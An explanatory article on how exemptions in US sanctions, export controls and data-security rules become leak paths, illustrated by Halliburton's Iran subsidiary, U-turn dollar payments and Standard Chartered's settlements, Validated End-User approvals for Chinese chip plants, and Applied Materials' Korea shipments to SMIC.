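# How ordinary-business exemptions become leak paths in technology controls

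## What these exemptions are and why rules contain them

Governments restrict what companies may sell, send or disclose to certain foreign countries, firms and people. Nearly all of these restrictions include written permission for some everyday business, which is called an ordinary-business exemption. Suppose a company has a subsidiary in a restricted country. The law lets the company send the subsidiary payroll records, so that it can pay its staff, but not customer data. If the company keeps both in one database and the payroll clerk's login opens all of it, the clerk can also see the customer data.

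The customer data can get out even if everyone in that story is honest. The exemption has become a leak path, a route by which the controlled item or its benefit reaches the party the drafters wanted to keep it from. The same can happen with spare parts for a machine or computer time in another company's data center.

### Who restricts what

Sanctions restrict dealings with named people, companies and governments, and sometimes with a whole country. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs US sanctions. Its strongest measure is blocking, which requires Americans to freeze any of the target's property they hold and bars them from doing business with the target unless OFAC allows it.

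The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technology need an export license, and for which destinations. Its controls can still apply after the first sale. The 2018 statute behind its powers, as summarized in BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), covers exports, onward shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The statute also lets BIS keep the Entity List, a list of foreign parties it considers a threat, and restrict what anyone may ship to them.

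Data-security rules are the newest of the three. The main one is the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), which took effect in April 2025. It bars companies from selling large collections of Americans' personal data, such as health, financial and location records, or data related to the US government, to "countries of concern", including China, or to people and firms tied to them. Companies may still sign employment, vendor and investment agreements that would give these parties access to the data, provided they meet set security requirements. The department argued that existing powers left a gap. For instance, the committee that reviews foreign investment looks at one deal at a time and has no authority over an ordinary purchase from a data broker.

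Permission from one agency is not permission from another. BIS's *Part 740*, which covers license exceptions to the export rules, includes a note that no exception can authorize a shipment under another agency's exclusive jurisdiction. The payroll company could comply with OFAC's rules and still violate the Justice Department's with the same file.

### Three families of exemption

An affiliate exemption lifts a rule's restrictions on dealings within a company group, whether between a parent and its subsidiary or between two sister companies. The Justice Department's rule has one for "corporate group transactions", according to the contents list in CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, *Subpart E—Exempt Transactions*.

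A routine-operations exemption allows activities that keep existing operations running, such as repairs, software updates, banking or travel. Some are very narrow. Under Part 740, exporters may send certain missile-related parts even to countries under a US arms embargo, but only as one-for-one replacements for equipment that went there legally, so the number of parts in service does not rise.

The remaining family is the compliance transfer, which is exempt because another law, regulator, auditor or court requires it. For example, US sanctions forbid dealings with Russia's central bank, but OFAC's *General License No. 13O* allows Americans, and companies they own or control, to obtain permits and pay Russian taxes, fees and import duties.

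One transaction can belong to all three families. Payroll sent to a subsidiary is both a transaction between affiliates and a routine operation, and local employment law may well require it. A company with several exemptions available will pick the loosest, so drafters gain little by tightening only one.

### The legal forms

A general license is a standing permission that anyone who meets its terms may use. OFAC calls these licenses self-executing, whereas a company that needs a specific license must apply and wait for an answer. Some general licenses are narrow and short-lived. OFAC's *General License GG* (2026), dated October 21, 2026, gave companies until November 20 to finish their dealings with the firm Karnakis and Karnakis and any entity in which it held half or more. Payments to a blocked person had to go into a frozen account. OFAC can also suspend general licenses, as it did on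 August 24, 2026, with five for Iran, including those for academic exchanges and personal remittances. *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026) gave users about two weeks to wind down.

The export-control counterpart is the license exception, which allows a shipment that meets stated conditions to go without an individual license. An exporter who uses one certifies that the conditions are met and must keep records. BIS may revoke any exception without notice, and it may order a shipment in transit to return or unload at any port of call. It also bars the use of exceptions for sensitive goods, though unevenly. Under the December 2025 text, a range of chipmaking tools and related technology could go to China without an individual license only under an exception for government use. Several more exceptions were available for advanced AI chips,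 including the one for servicing and replacement.

The third form is a clause that takes a transaction out of the rule altogether. Several exemptions in the Justice Department's rule begin "This part does not apply to data transactions", as in the travel clause reproduced by CustomsMobile. Such a clause has no expiry date, and drafters must write any conditions into the clause itself. Agencies cannot withdraw some exemptions. The statute behind most US sanctions bars the president from regulating personal communications and ordinary travel, so only Congress could remove those exemptions.

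Under all of these forms, the company judges for itself whether it qualifies, and usually no official sees the transaction before it happens. The wording therefore matters a great deal. OFAC's licenses repeatedly require the permitted act to be "ordinarily incident and necessary" to some named activity. "Ordinarily incident" covers whatever normally goes along with the activity, while "necessary" is stricter. If most companies give payroll clerks abroad a login to the full database, the login is arguably an ordinary incident of paying staff, but it is hardly necessary if a separate payroll file would do. The Justice Department's travel clause includes "ordinarily incident" but not "necessary".

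### Why drafters include them

The simplest reason for these exemptions is that people need to be paid. OFAC's *General License No. 4A* (2026) permits the bank transfers that employees of foreign embassies in Cuba need for their personal spending. Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026) lists four licenses that OFAC issued concerning the International Criminal Court in October 2026, including one for pension payments and another for telecommunications and enterprise software. A court can't work without phones and computers, and there is also a safety argument for exempting software, because a network that stops receiving security updates endangers everyone connected to it, including people the sanctions don't target.

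Rules also contain exemptions because companies have to obey local law. A company with an office in Moscow owes Russian taxes regardless of US sanctions, and if US rules barred it from paying them, it would have to break one country's law or the other's. These exemptions can last for years. *OFAC issues new Russia-related general license to permit tax and license payments* (2023), by the law firm Willkie, describes a version of the Russian tax license that ran from August to November 2023 and covered only payments that a company's day-to-day operations in Russia required. OFAC was still renewing the license more than three years later, when it issued version 13S, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 8, 2026* (2026).

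Drafters also use exemptions to spare people and countries the rule isn't aimed at. After OFAC sanctioned the Russian oil company Lukoil, it let some of Lukoil's retail service stations keep operating to limit the effect on retail consumers, according to OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). BIS leaves license exceptions open for shipments of crime-control equipment to Australia, India, Japan, New Zealand and NATO members, but closes most of them for other countries. The US remote access rule of November 2026, which restricts the use of AI chips over a network, added license requirements for chips going to five more countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for qualifying customers headquartered in the US.

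Exemptions also spare officials from spending their time on license applications for harmless shipments, though the published numbers on this burden are small. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by parties on the Entity List and some other lists, and then suspended it for a year. Thomson Reuters' *BIS suspends 50% affiliate ownership rule* reports the agency's estimate that the suspension would save about 245 license applications. BIS puts the time to fill in an application at 29.7 minutes, which makes roughly 120 hours of form-filling across all the companies concerned. That total leaves out the time officials spend reviewing each application, the wait for an answer and the work of tracing who owns a customer. The case for exempting routine business rests mostly on burdens like these, which are harder to count.

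The reasons for these exemptions are stronger for some controls than for others. Sanctions can still work if a company pays modest taxes in Moscow. A technology control, however, is meant to deny someone a working capability, and spare parts and maintenance keep that capability working. An exemption for upkeep therefore provides part of what the control is meant to withhold, and it provides more each year because more of the equipment would have worn out without it.

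### Four ways for something to get through

When a controlled item reaches the wrong party, the remedy depends on what part the exemption played.

| What happened | In the payroll example | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption used as written | The payroll records go abroad as permitted, and the police there demand them from the subsidiary | Narrow the exemption or drop it |
| Exemption stretched beyond its purpose | The company opens the whole database to the subsidiary because the payroll is in it | Tie the permission to a purpose and require separate storage |
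| Exemption claimed falsely | A manager sends the customer list in a file labeled "payroll" | Records, audits and penalties |
| Gap: never an exemption | The rule covers sending files, and staff abroad read customer records on a screen | Extend the control itself |

The line between the first two rows depends on how the exemption is worded. If it covers "any data shared with a subsidiary for business purposes", the company that opens its whole database is lawfully using it as written, even if the drafters didn't expect that. If it covers only what is necessary for paying staff, the same act stretches the exemption and may violate the rule.

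People often confuse gaps in a rule with evasion of it, and regulators' own language sometimes adds to the confusion. Before November 2026, US controls on AI chips dealt mainly with physical shipment, and a Chinese company could rent time on the same chips in a third country. BIS (2026) presented the remote access rule as a way to ensure that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented" this way. But a renter who broke no rule had not circumvented anything in the legal sense. Stopping conduct that existing rules don't cover requires a new rule, and prosecutors can do little until then.

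### What the company knew

A false claim differs from an honest mistake in what the company knew, and under US law a company can't escape liability by choosing not to find out. Many export controls apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" that an item is going to a forbidden user or use. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, which officials may infer from deliberate avoidance of the facts. The Justice Department's data rule also covers what a company reasonably should have known. Sanctions are stricter, because OFAC can impose a civil penalty on a company that did not know it was dealing with a blocked person.

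In the payroll example, the manager who relabels the customer list plainly knows. The law also treats a manager as knowing if they notice that the monthly payroll file has grown to fifty times its usual size and decide not to open it. The hard case is a supplier that is several steps from the final user and has asked the normal questions and received plausible answers. A knowledge standard protects that supplier, but it also means that a false answer further down the chain can let a controlled item through without anyone at the exporting company breaking the rule.

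### Who owns whom

Affiliate exemptions, and many of the prohibitions around them, need a test for when two companies belong together. US rules rely on three.

Under the 50 percent test in OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), a company is blocked if one or more blocked persons together own half or more of it, directly or indirectly, even if its name appears on no list. Crowell & Moring's *OFAC Changes Its Mind on Aggregate SDN Ownership* quotes the agency's example, in which two blocked persons each hold 25 percent of a company and together bring it under the rule. The test also applies through chains of ownership. If a blocked person owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, both companies are blocked, although the blocked person's economic share of B is only a quarter.

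A control test looks at who can direct the company's decisions, whatever the shareholding. An investor with 40 percent of the shares and the right to appoint most of the board has control but falls below the 50 percent ownership threshold. OFAC's general rule ignores such control, as Mondaq's *OFAC revises SDN ownership guidance* points out, though OFAC warns Americans to be careful with companies controlled this way because it may sanction them later. A bank can look up a shareholding, but an owner can avoid the rule by selling down to 49 percent. Control is harder to give up but also harder for an outsider to see.

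The newest test is based on where a company's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its ownership chain, has its headquarters. For advanced AI chips, BIS closes most license exceptions to any company, "wherever located", whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the export rules, which includes China). A data center firm in Singapore with a Chinese parent falls under this test even if neither company is on any list. If the parent moved its headquarters to Singapore, the test would no longer apply to the firm, even if the parent's owners stayed the same.

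A broad definition of "affiliate" makes a prohibition cover more companies, but it also lets more companies use an exemption. The Entity List currently has no ownership test in force. The Affiliates Rule set one at 50 percent, but it is suspended. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) ties the suspension to a trade deal between the United States and China, and in November 2026 BIS extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. Until then, a listed company's subsidiary that is not itself on the list is outside the Entity List's license requirements, though other controls may still apply to it. Companies can use this gap without claiming an exemption.

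## Iran sanctions: foreign subsidiaries and the dollar-clearing exemption

The US embargo on Iran left companies two ways to keep doing business with the country. It did not cover the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and a written exemption let US banks process dollar payments for Iranian customers as long as the payments began and ended abroad.

President Clinton imposed the embargo on Iran's oil industry in March 1995 and extended it to nearly all trade and finance on May 6, according to OFAC's *Iranian Transactions Regulations* (2008). The embargo bound "United States persons". The definition, quoted in *Dick Cheney, Iran and Halliburton* by the Office of Senator Frank R. Lautenberg, covers US citizens and permanent residents, anyone in the United States, and companies organized under US law, including their foreign branches. A branch is part of the company that opens it, but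 a subsidiary is a separate company under the law of the place where it registers. An American firm therefore could not sell to Iran from its own Dubai branch, but its Cayman Islands subsidiary could do so from an office in Dubai.

The parent, however, had to stay out of the subsidiary's business with Iran. Americans could not "facilitate" a foreign company's dealings with Iran, so a manager in Houston who approved a contract in Tehran broke the law even if the subsidiary could legally sign it. The Los Angeles Times, in *Grand Jury Steps Up Inquiry Into Possible Halliburton Ties to Iran*, described the conditions in practice as foreign registration, no American employees and independence from the parent.

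### Halliburton's Cayman company

Halliburton, a Houston oil-services company, became the public example of this gap. Its subsidiary Halliburton Products and Services Limited was registered in the Cayman Islands, had its main office in Dubai, and worked in Iran's oil and gas fields. In 2004 the CBS program *60 Minutes* reported that the Cayman office was little more than a mail drop and that the Dubai office shared space, phones and fax lines with a division of the Houston company. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, published as *Halliburton and U.S. Business Ties to Iran* (2007), Senator Byron Dorgan recounted these findings and put the subsidiary's Iranian business at hundreds of millions of dollars.

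In *Halliburton Testimony* (2007), Halliburton's corporate secretary, Sherry Williams, argued that the company had followed the law as everyone then understood it. The subsidiary dated from 1974, long before the embargo. It had about 133 employees, 41 of them living and working in Iran, and none of its directors, managers or employees was a US citizen or permanent resident. Local managers and the subsidiary's own board made the decisions. Three law firms had advised in 1995 that such a company fell outside the sanctions. Williams added that OFAC had left foreign subsidiaries out of every new sanctions program since 1986, and that only the older Cuban program still covered them.

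The Cayman subsidiary was an old company, but it may have taken on new business. NBC News, in a report quoted by the blog This Modern World, cited sources close to the investigation who said that Halliburton had previously dealt with Iran through at least five companies and moved all of that business into the subsidiary after the 1995 announcement. Lautenberg's office also obtained bid requests that Iran's national oil company sent in 1997 to a "Mr. McIntyre" and a "Mr. Proctor" in Dubai, but it could not establish who employed them. If they worked for KBR, the American subsidiary that shared the suite, then Americans may have been running the Iranian business, which would have made the whole arrangement illegal.

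That question got no public answer in the years that followed. OFAC had asked Halliburton about the subsidiary in 2001, reopened the matter in January 2004 and referred it to the Justice Department, and a grand jury subpoenaed documents that July. In January 2005 the company said it would take no new contracts in Iran, though according to Lautenberg it had just signed a deal to help drill the South Pars gas field. It finished its last work in Iran in April 2007. AP's *Halliburton completes work in Iran* quoted the company as saying it had heard nothing more from the Justice Department since answering the subpoena. Halliburton (2007) maintained that the business had been "clearly permissible".

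The rule was weak because it depended on who made the decisions. Iran received the drilling work whether a manager in Dubai or one in Houston approved it, and Halliburton's shareholders owned the profits in both cases. Williams replied that Iran would have had the work done anyway, since two large competitors, Schlumberger and Weatherford, had said they would stay in countries under US sanctions. This argument has some force for a service that companies from several countries can provide, but it would have much less for something only American firms could supply. In that case, though, a separate embargo rule already barred sending most US-made goods to Iran, whoever sold them.

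### Making the parent liable

Members of Congress had known about the gap from the beginning. A 1995 bill to cover foreign subsidiaries never became law, and in 2004 Lautenberg's proposal lost in the Senate by 49 votes to 50. Congress fixed the gap in section 218 of the Iran Threat Reduction and Syria Human Rights Act, which President Obama signed in August 2012. According to PolicyRisk's *Liability of Parent Companies for Violations of Sanctions by Foreign Subsidiaries*, section 218 gave the president 60 days to stop foreign companies that Americans own or control from knowingly doing business with Iran's government, if the same business would be illegal for an American.

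The penalty falls on the US parent, as LexBlog (2012) explained, so the government does not have to pursue a foreign company in a foreign court. It also does not have to prove that anyone in the United States took part. According to Mondaq (2012), a parent could be liable even if it knew nothing about the deals. Halliburton's old defense, that the subsidiary ran its own affairs, would not have worked. A parent could avoid the penalties by selling the subsidiary, or ending business with it, by February 6, 2013, according to Pillsbury's *US Companies Now Can Be Liable for Actions of Subsidiaries*.

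This liability extended to Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's holding company in Omaha, which owned the Turkish cutting-tool seller Iscar Turkey through a Dutch holding company. Between December 2012 and January 2016, Iscar Turkey made 144 shipments, worth $383,443, to two Turkish distributors. It knew the distributors would send the goods to a distributor in Iran whose customers included the government. Stempel and Heavey (2020), in *Berkshire Hathaway to pay $4.14 million to settle Iran sanctions violations claims*, report that Iscar Turkey's general manager had decided it was "inevitable" that the United States and Europe would lift their sanctions.

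Berkshire executives learned of the sales from an anonymous tip, and the company reported itself to OFAC in May 2016. It paid $4,144,651, nearly eleven times the value of the goods. According to Willkie (2020), the penalty started at $18.4 million, and OFAC reduced it because of the self-disclosure, Berkshire's cooperation and changes to its compliance procedures. Penalties this large give a parent company a reason to watch a small Turkish tool seller it might otherwise ignore. They do not help it see what the seller's distributors do with the goods, and in this case Berkshire relied on a tip.

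### General License H

OFAC made much of this trade legal again in the month of Iscar Turkey's last shipments. On January 16, 2016, as the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear program took effect, it issued *General License H*, which allowed foreign subsidiaries to do business with Iran, subject to exceptions. They still could not deal with blocked persons or with Iran's military, police or intelligence services, sell goods or services from the United States without separate permission, or move money through a US bank.

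The ban on facilitation still applied to Americans. A French subsidiary that takes an order from Tehran will probably record it in the email and accounting systems it shares with the rest of the group, and the servers may be in Ohio. The American parent could break the law just by leaving the subsidiary's login active.

OFAC therefore let parents share business systems for this trade on two conditions. A system had to be "automated", meaning it operated "passively and without human intervention" to help data flow between the parent and its foreign companies. It also had to be "globally integrated", meaning the whole worldwide group had access to it and generally used it. Goodwin's *U.S. Government Licenses Certain Iran-Related Transactions Conducted by Foreign Subsidiaries* (2016) took this to cover email, resource-planning software and other back-office services, and noted that people could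 still maintain the systems. ArentFox Schiff's *H Stands for 'Holy Moly!'* said an American who typed in data to create an Iranian customer's record would have exceeded the authorization.

American managers could also help make the initial decision to trade with Iran, write policies and train staff to make the trade possible, as Akin Gump explained in *What Implementation of the Iran Nuclear Deal Means for U.S. Companies*. After that, they could not take part in individual sales.

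Both conditions were sensible. The requirement of general use stopped a parent from building a special platform for the Iranian business and calling it IT support, and the ban on human intervention kept American employees' labor and judgment out of the deals. OFAC was also now letting subsidiaries share their parents' business systems, whereas critics in the Halliburton affair had treated a shared fax line as evidence that the subsidiary was not independent. But the automation test was based on the assumption that a system running by itself does only clerical work. Software that produced engineering designs would also run without human intervention, and OFAC would have had to rely on the word "passively" to exclude it.

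The US enforced the exceptions in at least one case. The Finnish subsidiary of Keysight Technologies, an American electronics company, sold US-made items to Iran when subsidiaries could otherwise trade there. Morrison Foerster's *Lessons Learned from OFAC's 2020 Enforcement Actions* explains that the sales were illegal because the items were made in the US. Keysight paid $473,157.

General License H lasted about two and a half years. After the United States left the nuclear deal, OFAC revoked it on June 27, 2018, and replaced it with permission for whatever was "ordinarily incident and necessary" to closing down the business. US Trade Monitor's *OFAC Formally Rescinds General License H* (2018) notes that parent companies could keep their shared systems available for this purpose. The text reproduced in Sidley's *Revocation of General License H* (2018) shows that OFAC also kept the two definitions.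 The ban on subsidiaries' dealings with Iran was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in February 2026, next to a provision that lets subsidiaries use the same general licenses as Americans.

### How a U-turn payment worked

General License H never allowed Iranian money to pass through US banks, but an older exemption did until November 2008. Traders and bankers around the world use dollars, and a bank outside the United States usually needs a US bank to move them. A complete ban on Iranian dollar payments would therefore have affected a French exporter selling legally to Iran under French law. Standard Chartered, a London bank, later said the exemption was meant to let other countries continue their dollar trade with Iran.

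Burns (2008), in *OFAC Cracks Down on U-Turns*, gives an example in which an Iranian company banks in Berlin and buys goods from France. If the price is $1 million, the payment goes like this:

1. The Iranian company tells Deutsche Bank in Berlin to pay the French seller's bank in Paris, and Deutsche Bank takes $1 million off the company's balance.
2. Deutsche Bank keeps a dollar account of its own, called a correspondent account, at a bank in the United States. It sends that bank an instruction to pay the Paris bank.
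3. The US bank takes $1 million from Deutsche Bank's account and credits the account that the Paris bank keeps at the same US bank or at another one.
4. The Paris bank adds $1 million to the seller's balance.

The dollars enter the American banking system and go straight out again, which is why bankers called the transfer a U-turn. Under *Payment and United States dollar clearing transactions involving Iran* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2008), the exemption applied only if both foreign banks were non-Iranian and the transfer did not debit or credit an Iranian account. In the example, the US bank debits and credits only the accounts of a German bank and a French bank, so the payment qualifies.

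The US bank cannot tell from its own accounts that a payment involves Iran, so it depends on the message that comes with the money. The same regulation required a US bank to determine that the underlying transaction was legal before it started a payment for a customer or credited the final recipient. In a U-turn the US bank is an intermediary and arguably does neither. New York's banking regulator nevertheless read the rule as putting the duty "squarely on U.S. banks".

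### Taking out the names

The best-documented case of banks hiding the Iranian side of these payments is Standard Chartered's. In February 2001 Iran's central bank, Bank Markazi, asked the London bank to open an account for the proceeds of Iranian oil sales. OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* describes how the two banks then worked out ways to keep Iranian names from Standard Chartered's New York branch.

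Part of the method was to split the payment instruction in two. On SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other instructions, an MT 103 message identifies everyone involved, from the payer to the final recipient's bank, while an MT 202 only tells one bank to pay another. When the money was going to an Iranian bank, London sent the full details in an MT 103 to a bank outside the United States and sent New York an MT 202 that didn't mention the Iranian bank. The industry calls this a cover payment, and Standard Chartered's Dubai branch also used it for customers with no connection to sanctions.

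An MT 202 has a field, number 52, for the bank that ordered the payment. If Standard Chartered's London staff left it blank, the bank's software could fill in the Iranian bank's code automatically. The staff therefore asked Bank Markazi to enter Standard Chartered's code instead, and when Markazi forgot, they entered it themselves. A written procedure from February 2004 told staff handling payments for Iranian banks to overtype the field with a period. The bank called this "repair". As the business grew, the bank built an electronic system with a separate repair queue for each Iranian client, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Order Pursuant to Banking Law § 39* (2012).

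US banks ran payments through filters that searched for names connected with sanctions, and a match could delay a payment while someone investigated. One of the bank's lawyers called such a delay "a deal-breaker" for new business. To avoid these delays, the bank routinely stripped the names even from payments that were legal.

With the names gone, a legal payment and an illegal one looked the same in New York. When a message gave the ordering bank as ".", the filter had nothing to match and the New York staff had no reason to ask questions. OFAC notes that the London procedure told staff to make sure each payment was a U-turn and to check it against a list of sanctioned parties. But the New York department found that those staff knew little more about the exemption than that a payment "had to be offshore to offshore". Two of the bank's executives wrote in 2005 that the checks did not assure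 them that a payment was unconnected to a prohibited transaction.

Regulators also had incomplete information. In September 2006 the New York authorities asked for a year of data on U-turns. According to the department, the bank found 2,626 transactions worth more than $16 billion but handed over only four days of data.

OFAC closed the exemption in stages. It excluded Bank Saderat, a large Iranian state-owned bank, from September 8, 2006, and Burns mentions that Bank Sepah also lost access before the general ban. Excluding particular banks was unreliable because it works only if payment messages name them. On November 10, 2008, OFAC deleted the U-turn paragraph. Its published reasons were the danger that Iran's banks posed to the US financial system, a UN Security Council resolution on Iran's nuclear and missile work, and warnings from the international body that sets anti-money-laundering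 standards. OFAC did not mention stripped messages. Family remittances, travel money and payments for licensed food and medicine could continue because separate paragraphs covered them.

### New York against Standard Chartered

On August 6, 2012, New York's Department of Financial Services accused Standard Chartered of scheming with Iran's government to hide about 60,000 transactions worth at least $250 billion. It called the bank "a rogue institution" and ordered it to explain why it should keep its license. Standard Chartered (2012) replied the same day that "well over 99.9%" of its Iranian transactions had met the U-turn rules and that the rest totaled less than $14 million.

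Both sides could be roughly right, because New York added up the payments with missing information and the bank added up those the exemption did not cover. In December 2012 OFAC agreed that the missing information affected about 60,000 payments worth $250 billion, and that the "vast majority" did not appear to have violated the Iran regulations. It found 488 Iranian transfers, worth $24 million, that apparently did.

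That is more than the bank had admitted, but still only about 0.01 percent of the money. If all 488 payments were among the 60,000, about 0.8 percent of payments broke the rules, so the share that complied was nearer 99.2 than 99.9 percent. These figures also rest partly on the bank's own work, since OFAC credited it with the historical review that identified the violations. Years later, outside lawyers and consultants needed the bank's full records and an analysis of about 150 million payment messages to establish what New York should have been able to check at the time.

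Within weeks the bank settled with the department for $340 million, and both sides agreed that the conduct involved at least $250 billion in transactions, according to a statement by the department's head, Lawsky, in *Standard Chartered agrees $340m Iran settlement*. In December the bank agreed to pay another $327 million, made up of $227 million forfeited under agreements with the Justice Department and the Manhattan district attorney and a $100 million penalty to the Federal Reserve. OFAC settled for $132 million and treated those payments as satisfying it. The December settlements also covered transfers for Sudan, Libya and Burma, which had no U-turn exemption. They included nearly $97 million in Sudanese transfers, about four times the Iranian amount. In 2019 the bank agreed to pay more than $1 billion in a second round of settlements over sanctions violations, according to JD Supra's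 *Standard Chartered Pays Over $1 Billion*.

In the 2012 agreements, Standard Chartered admitted that it had falsified the records of New York financial institutions and made false statements to regulators. Iran Watch's *Standard Chartered Bank Reaches $327 Million Settlement for Illegal Transactions* describes these as violations of New York state law. The violations did not depend on whether any payment met the exemption, so the bank could have been right that 99.9 percent of the payments did and still have broken the law.

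## Chip factories in China: pre-approved and in-house transfers

Under the Iran exemptions, companies and banks judged for themselves whether a deal qualified, and officials often learned of wrong judgments years later. For factories in China, the US government tried checking customers first. From 2007 it approved individual plants by name, and suppliers could then send those plants controlled equipment without a license for each shipment.

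Some approved plants belonged to the same company as the supplier, but common ownership alone had never exempted a transfer from licensing. A company that sends controlled technology to its own foreign subsidiary needs an export license unless an exception applies, as BIS restated in *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007). BIS declined commenters' requests to exempt technical information passing from American parents to their Chinese subsidiaries from its new controls, and to approve those subsidiaries more easily than other applicants.

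### How a plant got approval

BIS called the approval Validated End-User status, and it took the place of the ordinary license. *Export Controls* (2008), a study by GAO, Congress's audit agency, describes that license as permission for one American exporter to send specified items to one customer. Officials attached conditions to most licenses for chipmaking tools, such as a limit on how small the features of the finished chips could be.

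To get the status, a plant or its supplier had to list the items it wanted, the addresses where it would use them, its owners and subsidiaries, and any relationship with the government or the military. A committee from the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments then reviewed the applicant's record of purely civilian work and its compliance with US export rules. The committee had to agree unanimously to admit a plant but could remove one by majority vote.

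An approved plant could use the goods only for civilian purposes in facilities it controlled, and it needed BIS's permission to pass them on. The goods also had to fit the plant's business. For example, BIS said a chemical factory should not receive chipmaking equipment. Goods controlled for missile or crime-control reasons still required ordinary licenses. Exporters reported each February what they had sent the year before, and the plants had to open their records to American officials on request. Approved status had no expiry date.

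### The first five companies

In October 2007 BIS approved five companies with 14 sites. *Approved End-Users and Respective Eligible Items for the People's Republic of China* (2007) lists the Chinese operations of two American firms, Applied Materials and National Semiconductor, along with the aircraft-parts maker BHA Aerocomposite Parts and two chipmakers, Shanghai Hua Hong NEC and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC). In 2006 exporters obtained licenses to send these five companies about $54 million of the eligible goods, 18 percent of all licensed exports to China. Commerce hoped to shift time from familiar customers to unfamiliar ones.

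In its 2008 report *In China We Trust?*, the Wisconsin Project, a nonprofit that tracks the spread of weapons technology, objected to two of the five companies. Hua Hong NEC belonged, through a chain of companies, to China Electronics Corporation, a state conglomerate that makes military electronics. The State Department had sanctioned another of the conglomerate's subsidiaries in 2006 under a law against weapons proliferation to Iran and Syria. BHA's owners included AVIC I, the state company that built China's fighters and bombers.

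The group also described how a plant could cheat by ordering more of an item than it needed and passing the surplus to a military sister company. US officials would see only an annual total, perhaps long after the goods were in use. Chip factories use pressure transducers, for example, which uranium enrichment plants also need in large numbers.

The Wisconsin Project objected that the committee had approved the plants despite the danger from their owners, though it did not report that any goods had been diverted. In December 2008 the Commerce Department replied that approved companies went through a "much more rigorous and demanding interagency review" than a license required (BIS 2008). GAO found, however, that the committee had approved all five companies without any visits because its members already knew them from their license applications.

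The group raised a more specific problem in 2009, in *Newest Designation Reinforces Concerns About Validated End-User Program*. BIS had approved five sites for Aviza Technology's Chinese company, and one was a Beijing warehouse that shared an address with CEIEC, a state trading company, and its defense electronics department. CEIEC had been under US sanctions until the previous December. The warehouse's owner said it had stopped being a CEIEC subsidiary in 2005, but at least 70 shipments reached the United States in 2008 under its old name, which included "CEIEC".

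BIS suspended Aviza's status that December, after the company had filed for bankruptcy. It also suspended the status of a General Electric site in Bangalore, as the program had by then been extended to India. WTTL's *BIS Suspends VEU Approvals for Sites in China, India* (2010), a trade newsletter article, explains that GE had sold the business there to a French company and had asked BIS to withdraw the approval. The requirement to report major changes worked in this case, but GE had no reason to hide anything.

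### Inspecting the plants

The program also relied on American officials being able to visit the companies. In October 2007 China's Ministry of Commerce barred Chinese companies from hosting foreign officials for export-control inquiries without its permission. It also asked the Commerce Department to approve no more companies until the two governments had agreed on terms for visits. The department turned to a 2004 agreement on ordinary licensed shipments, which required the Chinese ministry to issue a statement about who would use the goods. In April 2008 American officials therefore asked the five companies to obtain these statements, which the program was supposed to make unnecessary.

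This made the exemption less attractive. By June 2008 only one of the three companies approved for chipmaking equipment had received any through the program, and 94 percent of US exports of such equipment to China still went under ordinary licenses, according to GAO. One approved company said some suppliers preferred their existing licenses to asking the Chinese government for another document. Another blamed a slow market, and a third was still upgrading its administrative systems. GAO recommended suspending the program until the inspection problem was solved, but the department disagreed.

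A January 2009 agreement let American officials audit an approved company's records and interview its employees, according to WTTL's *VEU Deal with Chinese Could Clear Five More Applications* (2009). The older agreement had allowed only physical checks. By then, five more applications had been pending for over a year, although BIS's rules gave the committee reviewing them 30 days to decide on a complete application.

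It is hard to know whether approved plants got less scrutiny than licensed ones. From fiscal year 2002 through 2007, the department approved 1,466 licenses for chipmaking equipment and materials going to China, and 903 of them required a check after shipment. GAO called the actual checks limited, but the department did not let it publish the number.

### SMIC on the Entity List

The Wisconsin Project had not objected to SMIC, the company that later caused the most concern. On September 25, 2020, BIS told Applied Materials, a large American maker of chipmaking machines, that it needed a license to send SMIC certain items because of the risk of military use. On December 18, BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, which extended the license requirement to all items subject to US export rules. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) summarizes the reasons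 as China's policy of merging military and civilian industry and evidence of SMIC's activities with "entities of concern" in the military sector. These reasons concern SMIC's connections rather than the diversion of any particular machine.

Validated End-User status probably contributed little to SMIC's growth in its later years. Between 2016 and 2020 SMIC bought 180 machines from Applied Materials for about $1.4 billion. The controls did not require a license for most of them, so SMIC could buy them without the exemption.

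### Applied Materials' route through Korea

Some of the machines were ion implanters, which shoot charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Applied Materials built the main modules in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped them straight to SMIC. In spring 2020, expecting new restrictions on customers such as SMIC, its trade compliance group began planning a different route, which the company called "dual-build":

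1. SMIC orders a machine, and Gloucester starts building the modules.
2. Gloucester ships the unfinished modules to a subsidiary, Applied Materials Korea, with nearly all the parts still needed.
3. The Korean subsidiary completes and tests them and sends them to SMIC in China.

The company made its last unlicensed shipment from Gloucester to SMIC four days before BIS's letter. The day after the letter, a manager wrote that the company had to go into "hyper drive" on Korea. The company set up the Korea process only for SMIC and kept shipping ion implanters to all other customers from Gloucester.

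Between March 2021 and June 2022, the Korean subsidiary sent equipment for 54 machines to SMIC and its subsidiaries on the Entity List without a license. Including two more attempted shipments, the equipment was worth $126,250,150. In the same period, Applied Materials was also shipping to SMIC affiliates that were not on the Entity List.

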